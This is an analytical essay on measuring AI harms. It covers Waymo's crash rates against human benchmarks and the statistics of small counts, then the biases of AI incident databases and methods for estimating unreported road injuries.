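Waymo's are the only self-driving cars in the United States for which outsiders can compute a crash rate, because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. The main peer-reviewed study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports to NHTSA, built the human benchmark from state crash records and mileage data, and sorted crashes into eleven types. Waymo's crashes with a serious injury or a death were 85% less frequent than the benchmark. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

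Waymo updates the comparison on its safety page, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles and also included Atlanta. It gives 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, which is enough to work out both counts:

expected = 55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58

observed = 58 − 55 = 3

The city figures imply that one of the three crashes was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. The figures include every serious crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

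Three is a small number, and chance alone could easily have made it one or six. The usual way to express this is an exact Poisson interval, which gives the range of long-run averages that could plausibly have produced the count. If the true average were 8.77, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three crashes or fewer. If it were 0.62, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. Dividing both by the expected count gives the 95% interval:

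0.62 ÷ 58 = 1%

8.77 ÷ 58 = 15%

So Waymo's rate of serious crashes is between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. This treats the benchmark as exact, which is reasonable with respect to random error because the benchmark is based on billions of miles. The benchmark could still be wrong for other reasons, but it would have to be more than six times too high for the interval to include the human rate.

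For less serious crashes, the counts are larger and the reduction is smaller. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with 1,024 expected, and about 80 in which an airbag went off, compared with 437. Both are reductions of 82%.

One weakness of the serious-crash figure is that Waymo has to request a police report for each case and marks the severity as unknown until the report arrives. If three more crashes were later classified as serious, the count would double and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

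### What zero crashes can show

Waymo's page gives a reduction of 100% in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because there were none. These three results are not equally informative. If crashes happen at a constant rate, the chance of having none in n miles is:

P(none) = e^(−rate × n)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%. Then rate × n = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3, so the upper 95% limit is:

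highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works with expected counts. Dividing 3 by the number of crashes human drivers would have had gives the highest plausible crash rate as a share of the human rate. The expected counts below are approximate because they come from Waymo's rounded benchmark rates.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Expected serious crashes | Observed | Highest plausible rate, as a share of the human rate |
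|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |

By this measure, Waymo's cars are almost certainly much safer than human drivers in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta the same "100%" is compatible with their being considerably more dangerous. *From the road* (2026), an earlier Waymo update, was more careful and said that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of no serious crashes over that distance.

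Deaths are rarer still. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 involvements in 50 million miles, so zero is unsurprising for Waymo. By the rule of three, Waymo's rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

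A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below 2.2 per 100 million miles. After one fatal crash, even one caused by another driver, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to 215 million miles. After two, it rises to 286 million. These figures apply to a fleet far safer than human drivers. A fleet only 20% safer would need about 3 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that its rate was lower.

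Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, and it publishes them only as part of the "serious injury or worse" group. It points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it depends on how closely the simulations match real driving.

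### A check from outside the company

Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage figures but decided for themselves which crashes to count. They read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They included doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's crash rate.

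That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, although that difference could be due to chance. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on two crashes, compared with an expected 1.9.

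The two studies disagree about San Francisco because their benchmarks for human drivers there are very different. Waymo raises its human injury rates to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, its benchmark is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles for Phoenix and 1.69 for Los Angeles, close to the IIHS study's 1.33 and 1.73. For San Francisco, Waymo's figure is about 4.6 and the IIHS study's is 1.27.

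The rates probably differ because the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area around San Francisco, while Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. With the lower human rate, corrected in the same way for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%, and its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%. Waymo's benchmark is probably more accurate, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs do. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo would expect from human drivers, so its benchmark deserves a closer look than those for the other cities.

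### Where the comparison could still go wrong

**Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and Waymo bases its correction on that national estimate. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting of airbag crashes or serious injuries, which if anything understates its advantage on those outcomes.

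**Changes in where the fleet drives.** A fleet that moves from quiet districts into busy ones will seem to get worse even if its software is just as good. In a San Francisco study described by Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's early testing took place in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, the human rate in the areas it served was more than 30% above that average. Suppose the software halves the risk on any street. Against a fixed county benchmark, the reduction would appear to be more than 50% during early testing but only about 35% after the launch. Waymo avoids this by recalculating the benchmark as its mileage shifts between areas.

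Waymo supplies both its crash reports and its mileage. NHTSA can punish a company that hides a crash, but no comparable rule covers the mileage. Still, an error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 80%. The company's written descriptions of crashes may be a bigger problem. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle struck the other. Data on points of contact showed that the self-driving car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because of the company's framing. The framing may also influence human readers to some extent, including those at IIHS.

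A self-driving taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside who could be injured. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample were empty, and that 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied cars. Jang, who looked at all companies, found that someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with people in the self-driving car, and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in injury share between driverless crashes and human drivers' crashes.

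Empty cars don't seem to explain most of Waymo's overall result. If every Waymo car had carried someone, and injury crashes had risen in the proportion that Jang's figures suggest, there would have been very roughly 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo also notes that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. In any case, putting fewer people in danger is a benefit, as long as the empty cars are not adding to traffic.

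### Harms that crash rates leave out

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for many years, accepts that they should cause less harm per mile than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he argues that this is only a starting point.

Some critics object to the benchmark because a new robotaxi has automatic braking and good tyres, while the average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and twenty-year-old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the roads as they are, as researchers did with airbags and stability control. It also cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that added a stricter benchmark. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. No similar comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers,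 because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to ask either how self-driving cars compare with the way people drive now or how they compare with how well a person could drive.

Koopman also argues that past results may not apply after a software update. Waymo replies that its mileage has grown so fast that recent driving dominates the total. About 50 million of its 271 million miles came in the second quarter of 2026. Comparing Waymo's last two data updates suggests that it had no serious crashes in that quarter, when human drivers would have had about eight, though some police reports may still be outstanding. At this scale, a few months of data would probably be enough to detect a software version as dangerous as a human driver. Detection could take years for a small fleet, or if only deaths were counted.

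Koopman's strongest argument is about who gets hurt. Koopman imagines a country where every car drives itself and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the dead are children hit by speeding robotaxis in school crossings. Few people would call that a success. Waymo's figures show no such shift so far, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, but a problem in one setting might not show up in such broad categories. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Human drivers also hit children near schools, but without a count of miles driven in school zones, nobody can say whether one such crash is more or fewer than expected.

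Other harms never enter the crash data. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, told the industry that there was a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters. If a blocked ambulance arrives late and the patient dies, the Standing General Order does not require a report, because there was no collision. There is also no benchmark, because no one records how often human drivers block ambulances. Even without one, a count of these events is useful, because each has an identifiable cause that the company can fix.

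Koopman proposes requiring a fleet to meet all of several minimum standards. It would have to cause no more harm overall than comparable human drivers, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, and obey the rules of the road unless there was a good reason not to. This seems right, and it fits injury surveillance well because it mostly means calculating rates for separate groups and recording hazards.

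Koopman would also rather judge transport by deaths per resident, since cheap robotaxis may lead people to travel more. Waymo miscalculates when it answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out its safety benefit. Robotaxis that are 80% safer than human drivers would have to drive five times as far as the drivers they replace to cancel out that benefit. But robotaxi trips that replace bus rides, or that nobody would otherwise have made, can add crashes however few miles they cover.

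### What the RAVE checklist asks for

Researchers could reach a wide range of answers from the same data, depending on the many decisions they make. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes fifteen recommendations for studies that compare self-driving cars with a benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Its authors came from universities, insurers, IIHS and self-driving companies, including Waymo and its former rival Cruise.

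Five of the recommendations concern validity. Researchers should align both the crashes and the miles in the two groups, prefer outcomes they can measure directly, take care when transforming the data, and quantify uncertainty. Where they cannot remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the self-driving car look worse. This last rule is important because companies with an interest in the result helped write the list.

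Another five recommendations are for researchers to be open about their data sources, the make-up of both groups, the fleet, each step of the analysis and its limitations. The last five deal with interpretation. Researchers should build on earlier work, ask a specific question and draw only conclusions that the design supports. They should be cautious about using minor crashes to predict severe ones, because the causes can differ. They should also report crashes per mile, not miles per crash. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

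The checklist is voluntary, and it cannot supply missing data. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. They also want the agency to grade injuries on the police KABCO scale and to mark one main record for each crash. They had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before they could start reading them, and this step will not be practical as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

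### Which other AI systems have a human benchmark?

Comparison with a benchmark works best for AI systems that take over a task people already do and record. For example, radiologists missed strokes before hospitals bought software to find them, so a hospital can compare the share missed with and without the software. As on the roads, the comparison is fair only if the patients are similar and the hospital looks equally hard for mistakes in both groups.

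Hiring software can also be compared with a human benchmark, the decisions of recruiters. In the earlier example of biased screening software, 100 women lost an interview because of the bias. If human recruiters would have wrongly turned away 80, the software added 20 cases of harm, but if they would have turned away 150, it prevented 50. The 100 women have suffered an injustice either way, so a regulator would want both the total and the difference from the human benchmark.

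For chatbots, the alternative is much less clear. Someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot might otherwise have called a helpline, searched the web, woken a friend or spoken to nobody. A chatbot could be worse than a trained counsellor but better than talking to no one. Comparing users with non-users would not show the chatbot's effect, because people who confide in a chatbot may already be lonelier or more unwell. A fairer test would offer a safer version of the chatbot to a random half of users and compare the two groups. The older version would then be the benchmark, so the result would show whether the change helped, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

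Investment scams existed long before deepfakes, so the benchmark for AI-enabled fraud is the amount criminals would have stolen without AI, which nobody can observe directly. The benchmark for sexual deepfakes is easier to estimate. It is close to zero because faked sexual images were rare when making one took skill and hours of editing, so nearly all current cases would not have happened without AI.

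## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

A benchmark is only useful alongside a reliable count of cases. For most AI harms other than self-driving crashes, the count has to come from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor or AIAAIC. Their methods for finding events differ, and nobody knows what share of all AI harms any of them records.

### How the three collections work

People fill the AI Incident Database by hand. Anyone can submit an article through a web form, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. Most submissions come from a small group. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the first 5,866 submissions, and Agarwal and Nene found that four people had submitted about half of the incidents in the database in May 2024. Most contributors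 submit stories they happen to read, but some look for more using keyword alerts or Google Translate.

The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 and 1,597 by 27 July 2026, the date of the copy used in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). By late September, the newest entry on its front page was number 1697, though entry numbers are slightly higher than the total number of incidents.

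This growth depends partly on what the editors choose to look for. Atherton (2026), summarising the 148 entries from May to July, explained that some came from working through older reporting and that the batch included a cluster from Kosovo. In September 2026 the editors added two incidents in which American police officers had used licence-plate readers to track women they were or had been involved with. One of these entries rests on a news story from October 2022, but a count by date of entry would still show a small rise in police stalking in September 2026.

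The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. According to the OECD, one language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model then uses three articles from leading outlets to write a summary and assign a severity.

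To find duplicates, the software picks the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event. This works poorly for long-running stories because of the four-day limit on gathering articles.

By September 2026 the OECD monitor had about 17,600 entries, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for daily intake, about 10 and about 30. The second is probably closer, because the total rose by about 3,100 in the roughly four months after Mengesha and colleagues counted, or about 25 a day.

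The larger total includes hazards and duplicates, so it doesn't mean that the monitor finds ten times as many harms. More than a third of the entries that Mengesha and colleagues counted were hazards, and their search for cases of self-harm showed that duplicates are common. Some hazards are barely events. In November 2026, for example, a model at the OECD monitor classified an article about lobbying over AI infrastructure as a hazard because the security risks in it were plausible, although nothing had happened.

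AIAAIC, like the AI Incident Database, takes submissions from the public and reviews them before publishing. AIAAIC says on its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, that it is especially interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a controversy. AIAAIC had 905 entries in May 2024, and a later description, reposted by the research blog beSpacific as *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gives more than 1,000.

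Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of AIAAIC's entries concerned the United States and 2% concerned India, which is more than 80 times as many entries per resident for the United States. Americans probably used AI more than Indians did, but almost certainly not 80 times more. Agarwal and Nene also found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so an event that appears in both databases may not have two independent sources.

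| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,597 incidents (July 2026) | About 17,600 incidents and hazards (September 2026) | 905 entries (May 2024), later over 1,000 |
| Sources | Mostly news articles from contributors, almost all in English | Automated feed of world news | Media coverage and public submissions |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
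| Duplicates | Editors attach new reports to existing entries | Software compares summaries, but often splits stories that last more than four days | Reviewers check submissions before publishing |
| Case definition | Alleged harm or near harm, under rules that change over time | Actual harm, with plausible harm in a separate category | An event that becomes public, or a controversy |
| Severity | No grade of its own, though outside groups add them | A language model assigns it | Hard to judge, and only paying members can see the harm data |
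| Exposure | None | None | None |
| Completeness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### How a harm becomes an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with a series of filters. Some harms pass through far more easily than others. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet. An incident like that is more likely to be recorded than a hypothetical case in which credit-scoring software, in a country where few people speak English, unfairly lowers the scores of everyone from certain postcodes.

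First, somebody has to notice the harm. The crash was obvious, but a rejected borrower sees only a refusal, which could have many innocent explanations. This step favours sudden physical events over harms that are slow or, like discrimination, visible only in statistics.

Someone must then connect the harm with AI. This is easy when a car has no driver, but a borrower may not know that software made the decision about their loan, and a victim of a cloned voice may never doubt that the caller was human. Harms from products that people recognise as AI, such as chatbots and robotaxis, are therefore more likely to be recorded than harms from software that institutions use internally. One recent entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an AI transcription tool that falsely added the use of psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's medical record. Patients who never read their records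 would not discover such a mistake.

The harm must then be disclosed. Police and regulators investigate a serious road crash whether or not the company wants them to. A bank, however, has a strong incentive to keep quiet about its software, and a borrower harmed by it may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Harms are more likely to be disclosed when they occur in regulated industries or when the victims have money, lawyers or a public platform.

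Journalists also choose which incidents are worth reporting, and they tend to favour novelty, drama and famous names. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. It found that 16 large technology companies had developed or deployed the systems involved in 35% of the incidents. Part of that share reflects how many people use their products, but the national press is also more likely to cover a failure at Google than the same failure at a regional lender.

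A contributor then has to see the article and submit it to the AI Incident Database. This step causes most of the database's tilt towards English. In May 2024 the most common source was the *Guardian*, with 143 reports, followed by *The Verge* and the *New York Times*. Contributors' own interests may also affect which incidents are recorded. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspect that such cases may be emphasised because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of press interest. One frequent submitter told the researchers that the search for articles ended when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

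Finally, an editor or a language model has to accept the report. Editors would probably file the credit-scoring story as an issue rather than an incident unless it included identifiable victims. Errors at this step can also inflate the count, as with the OECD's hazards.

Small differences at each step produce a large difference at the end. Suppose one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six steps, and another has a 40% chance:

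0.8⁶ = 26%

0.4⁶ = 0.4%

The first is only twice as likely to pass any given step, but 64 times as likely to end up in the database.

The chance that a database records an incident changes from year to year, for example when an editor takes an interest in licence-plate readers or a contributor with a new translation tool starts to cover another country. These changes can distort trends, whereas a constant bias, such as the one from counting only road deaths within 30 days of a crash, would cancel out.

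Delays also make recent months look safer than they were. Abraham and colleagues found that reports of autonomous vehicle incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. For deepfakes since 2021, the average was 17 days and the median was one day. A chart of both would therefore understate recent vehicle incidents much more than recent deepfakes. There is a further delay before a published report is entered in the database. The police officer's case in the 2022 story was entered nearly four years after publication.

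### What companies disclose

Companies often know about failures that no journalist has heard of, so they could fill some of the gaps. The editors of the AI Incident Database hoped they would, and in 2023 began tagging official responses from developers and deployers. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were public statements from the company responsible. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, politicians and other outsiders, or comments that a journalist had obtained. No company seemed to have sent its response directly to the database, and the five official statements contained little that would help another developer avoid the same mistake.

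Chincholikar and Chawla looked for disclosure of AI incidents in the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which have legal force. Of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026, they were able to match 307 to companies listed in the United States, 21 in all. They then searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events for the 12 months after the incident.

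| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases it covered both the technology and the type of harm, and in the rest it covered only one. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure and found nothing they had missed.

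These figures do not show that companies broke the law, because companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Four very large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 78% of the matched incidents, and a chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice will rarely affect the finances of a company that size. The incidents that did reach the filings mostly had large financial effects or led to formal legal action. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from Cruise. Companies may also have discussed some of the missing incidents openly elsewhere, such as on their websites.

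The study shows that securities filings cannot replace news reports as a source of cases. It cannot be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from the AI Incident Database, because all of its cases came from that database. Estimating that number would require finding incidents in company records and checking whether they appear in the database.

The matching process also showed that many entries are hard to use for calculating rates, because an analyst who doesn't know whose product was involved can't ask that company how many people used it. Of the 1,389 incidents, 398 had entries that named only individuals or generic actors such as "scammers", and in another 400 the researchers could not identify the organisation with enough confidence.

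### A test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a database built from news with an official record. Companies that test them in California must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must report their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the number of these collisions each month with the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, but the dates span 74.

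The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months, in case the news lagged behind the crashes, raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was still not statistically significant.

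They then assigned each month in each series to one of their six phases of risk, according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. In terms of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This is almost no agreement. The third comparison used an algorithm to find dates when the average level of a series changes. It found five in the DMV's figures and three in the database's. Two dates, February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both.

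The database and the DMV's collision records diverged after Cruise's operations were suspended following the October 2023 crash. In the DMV's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, incidents were somewhat more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though chance could explain the difference. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to the extra press coverage. Someone who relied on the database alone might have concluded that the suspension had made things worse.

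### Were the two series comparable?

The test is less decisive than it appears from these figures, because the two series cover different incidents. The DMV's reports cover self-driving test cars in California, while the database series also includes incidents from other places and incidents involving Teslas, which need a human driver to supervise them. Richards and colleagues counted 41 entries about Tesla crashes at around the same time, so the overlap with the DMV's cars may be fairly small. Two of the three incidents with the highest severity grade were not self-driving crashes. One was about the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and the other was about whether Tesla had misrepresented its software.

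The monthly counts are also too small to produce a high correlation. Suppose the database contained a random one in twelve of California's collisions, which would give roughly as many incidents as it had. If the DMV recorded about nine collisions a month with a standard deviation of five, the correlation would be about 0.4, because the database's monthly counts, between zero and four, would vary so much by chance. If half of the database's incidents concerned other places or other kinds of vehicle, the expected correlation would fall to about 0.2. With so few months of data, nobody could distinguish 0.2 from 0.123.

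The phases have a similar problem. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the scheme puts such months in a separate phase, "no evidenced occurrence". No month in the DMV's series was in that phase, so the two series could agree in at most 46% of months. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, or 33%, compared with roughly 21% expected by chance. Kappa for those months is about 0.15, which is better but still poor.

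The dates of change are even less informative. All six dates that the algorithm found across the two series are a multiple of five months after January 2019, so it seems to have considered only every fifth month, which leaves 14 possible dates. Three of these picked at random would match at least two of the DMV's five about 27% of the time. The two matches are therefore weak evidence that the database follows the official record, and the three DMV dates without a match are weak evidence that it doesn't.

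Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by the miles that companies reported to the DMV between December 2020 and November 2024. The number of incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. They suggest that more driving, not greater danger, explains the incidents. This may well be true, but the decline was not statistically significant, since a trend at least that large would appear about 27% of the time if the rate were not changing (p = 0.274). Their average rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles is also unreliable, because the 39 incidents came from several places while the 23.4 million miles were all driven in California.

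The comparison shows that monthly counts from the AI Incident Database are no substitute for official collision counts, but not whether the database misses serious crashes, which matters more. A fairer test would be to list every collision in California in which a self-driving car injured someone and check how many are in the database.

### What a biased collection is good for

The AI Incident Database names FARS and the Federal Aviation Administration as models, but its main aim is to stop developers from repeating old failures, which doesn't require representative entries. A charity that wants to put a chatbot on its helpline can learn from the incident in which a helpline chatbot told people with eating disorders to diet, even if nobody knows how common such failures are.

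Richards and colleagues think the database has fallen short of this aim because news stories rarely explain what went wrong technically. Aviation investigators, by contrast, spend months on a crash and publish what they find. Richards and colleagues point to Carl Macrae, who identified 24 sources of risk from public reports on the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Macrae could do this because official investigators had examined the crash, but most AI incidents get no such investigation. The criticism seems right but slightly too harsh, because a developer can learn from a story that a failure is possible, even if the story doesn't explain the cause, and then test for it.

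A biased collection can also be good at revealing new kinds of harm, since one credible case is enough to show that something can happen. Suppose a database picks up only one case in a hundred, independently of the others. If a new harm affects 300 people, the chance that at least one of them appears is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

The same database would be useless for estimating how many people were harmed, because a single entry could cover anywhere from a few victims to several hundred.

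Richards and colleagues also propose using incident databases to study how people and institutions react to AI harms. In one incident, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. The 21 tagged responses are detailed enough to follow what parents, the school, the police and politicians did. The parents organised meetings, the police struggled because they could not recover any images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images.

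Their statistical findings are weaker than their case studies. They argue that a response is no more likely when the culprit is known. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 with responses. With so few incidents, that gap could easily be due to chance. Incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible made up 9% of the total and 29% of those with responses, a difference too large to be due to chance. But most of those incidents involved deepfakes, which surged in 2023, just as the editors began tagging responses. Most of the responses also came from people other than those responsible for the incidents.

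Experts may also learn more by reading the entries than by counting them. Abraham and colleagues tried this with self-driving incidents, excluding Teslas and focusing on California. They picked out Waymo's first incident in the state in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023, and argued that these marked the main changes in the amount of self-driving. This is a sensible way to use the database, but a weak test of the method, because the researchers already knew the industry's history. A better test would give the entries to people who didn't know that history.

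These uses all depend on the harm having a reasonable chance of making the news. If only one in 10,000 victims of the unfair credit-scoring software appeared in a database, the software would have to harm about 30,000 people before there was a 95% chance of even one entry. Finding no entries for that kind of harm is therefore very weak evidence that it is rare.

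## Estimating harms that were never reported

Police records also miss many road injuries. Epidemiologists have several ways to estimate how many are missing, and most involve comparing the records with a second source. For AI harms, a good second source is often hard to find.

### Matching police and hospital records

The most direct method is record linkage. Researchers compare two lists of casualties, such as police reports and hospital admissions, to find records that describe the same person in the same crash. If police files contain 55 of every 100 people admitted to hospital after a crash, police ascertainment (the share of true cases that police record) is about 55% for injuries of that severity.

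*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of crash reports that also reviews earlier linkage research, gives that result for Scotland. In Queensland, only about a third of road injuries had a matching police record. In Hong Kong, police recorded nearly 60% of crashes that needed hospital care, but only about a third when the victims were children or cyclists. A city that relied on police data alone would therefore underestimate the danger to cyclists compared with drivers.

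In some places police miss most deaths too. *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* matched three sources for a road in Pakistan and found 119 deaths in 2008, of which police had recorded 27. Linking records can also show where cases go missing. For *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal*, local people recorded 110 crashes and noted that police had attended 46 of them, but the researchers found only 13 of those 46 in the police data. Either officers often filed no report, or the two records were too different to match.

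Matching records is difficult without names. Samuel, Sankhulani and colleagues (2012), in *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries*, compared hospital and police records of road deaths in the Lilongwe district of Malawi. Most of the victims in the hospital records were dead on arrival, and many were never identified. The researchers accepted a match if the sex, place and type of injury agreed, the ages were within five years of each other, and the times were within three hours of each other, and they allowed one detail to be missing.

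Fraud looks like the easiest AI harm to link across records. A bank's record of a fraudulent transfer has an exact amount, a date and an account number, and a police report about the same transfer should have them too. Linking the two would show what share of known frauds the police record, though the use of a cloned voice would often be missing from both sources.

Suicides would be much harder to match to chatbot accounts. A coroner has a legal name, but the chatbot company may have only an email address. To confirm a match, the company would have to search very private conversations, and it would probably need a court order or the family's consent.

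### From a share to a multiplier

Once researchers know what share of cases goes unreported, they can scale up the recorded count:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share unreported)

NHTSA's report *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 59.7% of crashes that damage only property and 31.9% of crashes that injure someone go unreported. The multipliers for estimating total crashes from reported ones are therefore about 2.5 and 1.5. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* gives 4.40 million police-reported damage-only crashes and 1.70 million injury crashes, which implies totals of roughly 10.9 million and 2.5 million. These totals are only approximate, because Blincoe and colleagues also corrected for people whom police had wrongly marked as uninjured.

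The unreported share falls steeply with severity:

| Worst injury to a person in an injury crash | Share unreported |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Minor (MAIS 1) | 34% |
| Moderate (MAIS 2) | 27% |
| Serious (MAIS 3) | 6% |
| Severe, critical or fatal | 0% |

The National Academies, which advise the US government, note that a crash may go unreported because the drivers settle privately, the damage falls below the legal threshold for a report, or an injury is not obvious at first. These reasons apply mostly to minor crashes, so using one multiplier for all severities would add far too many serious injuries and too few minor ones. Underreporting also varies by type of crash. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) used a statistical model of impact speeds to estimate that 77% of damage-only rear-end collisions go unreported, which would mean a multiplier of 4.3.

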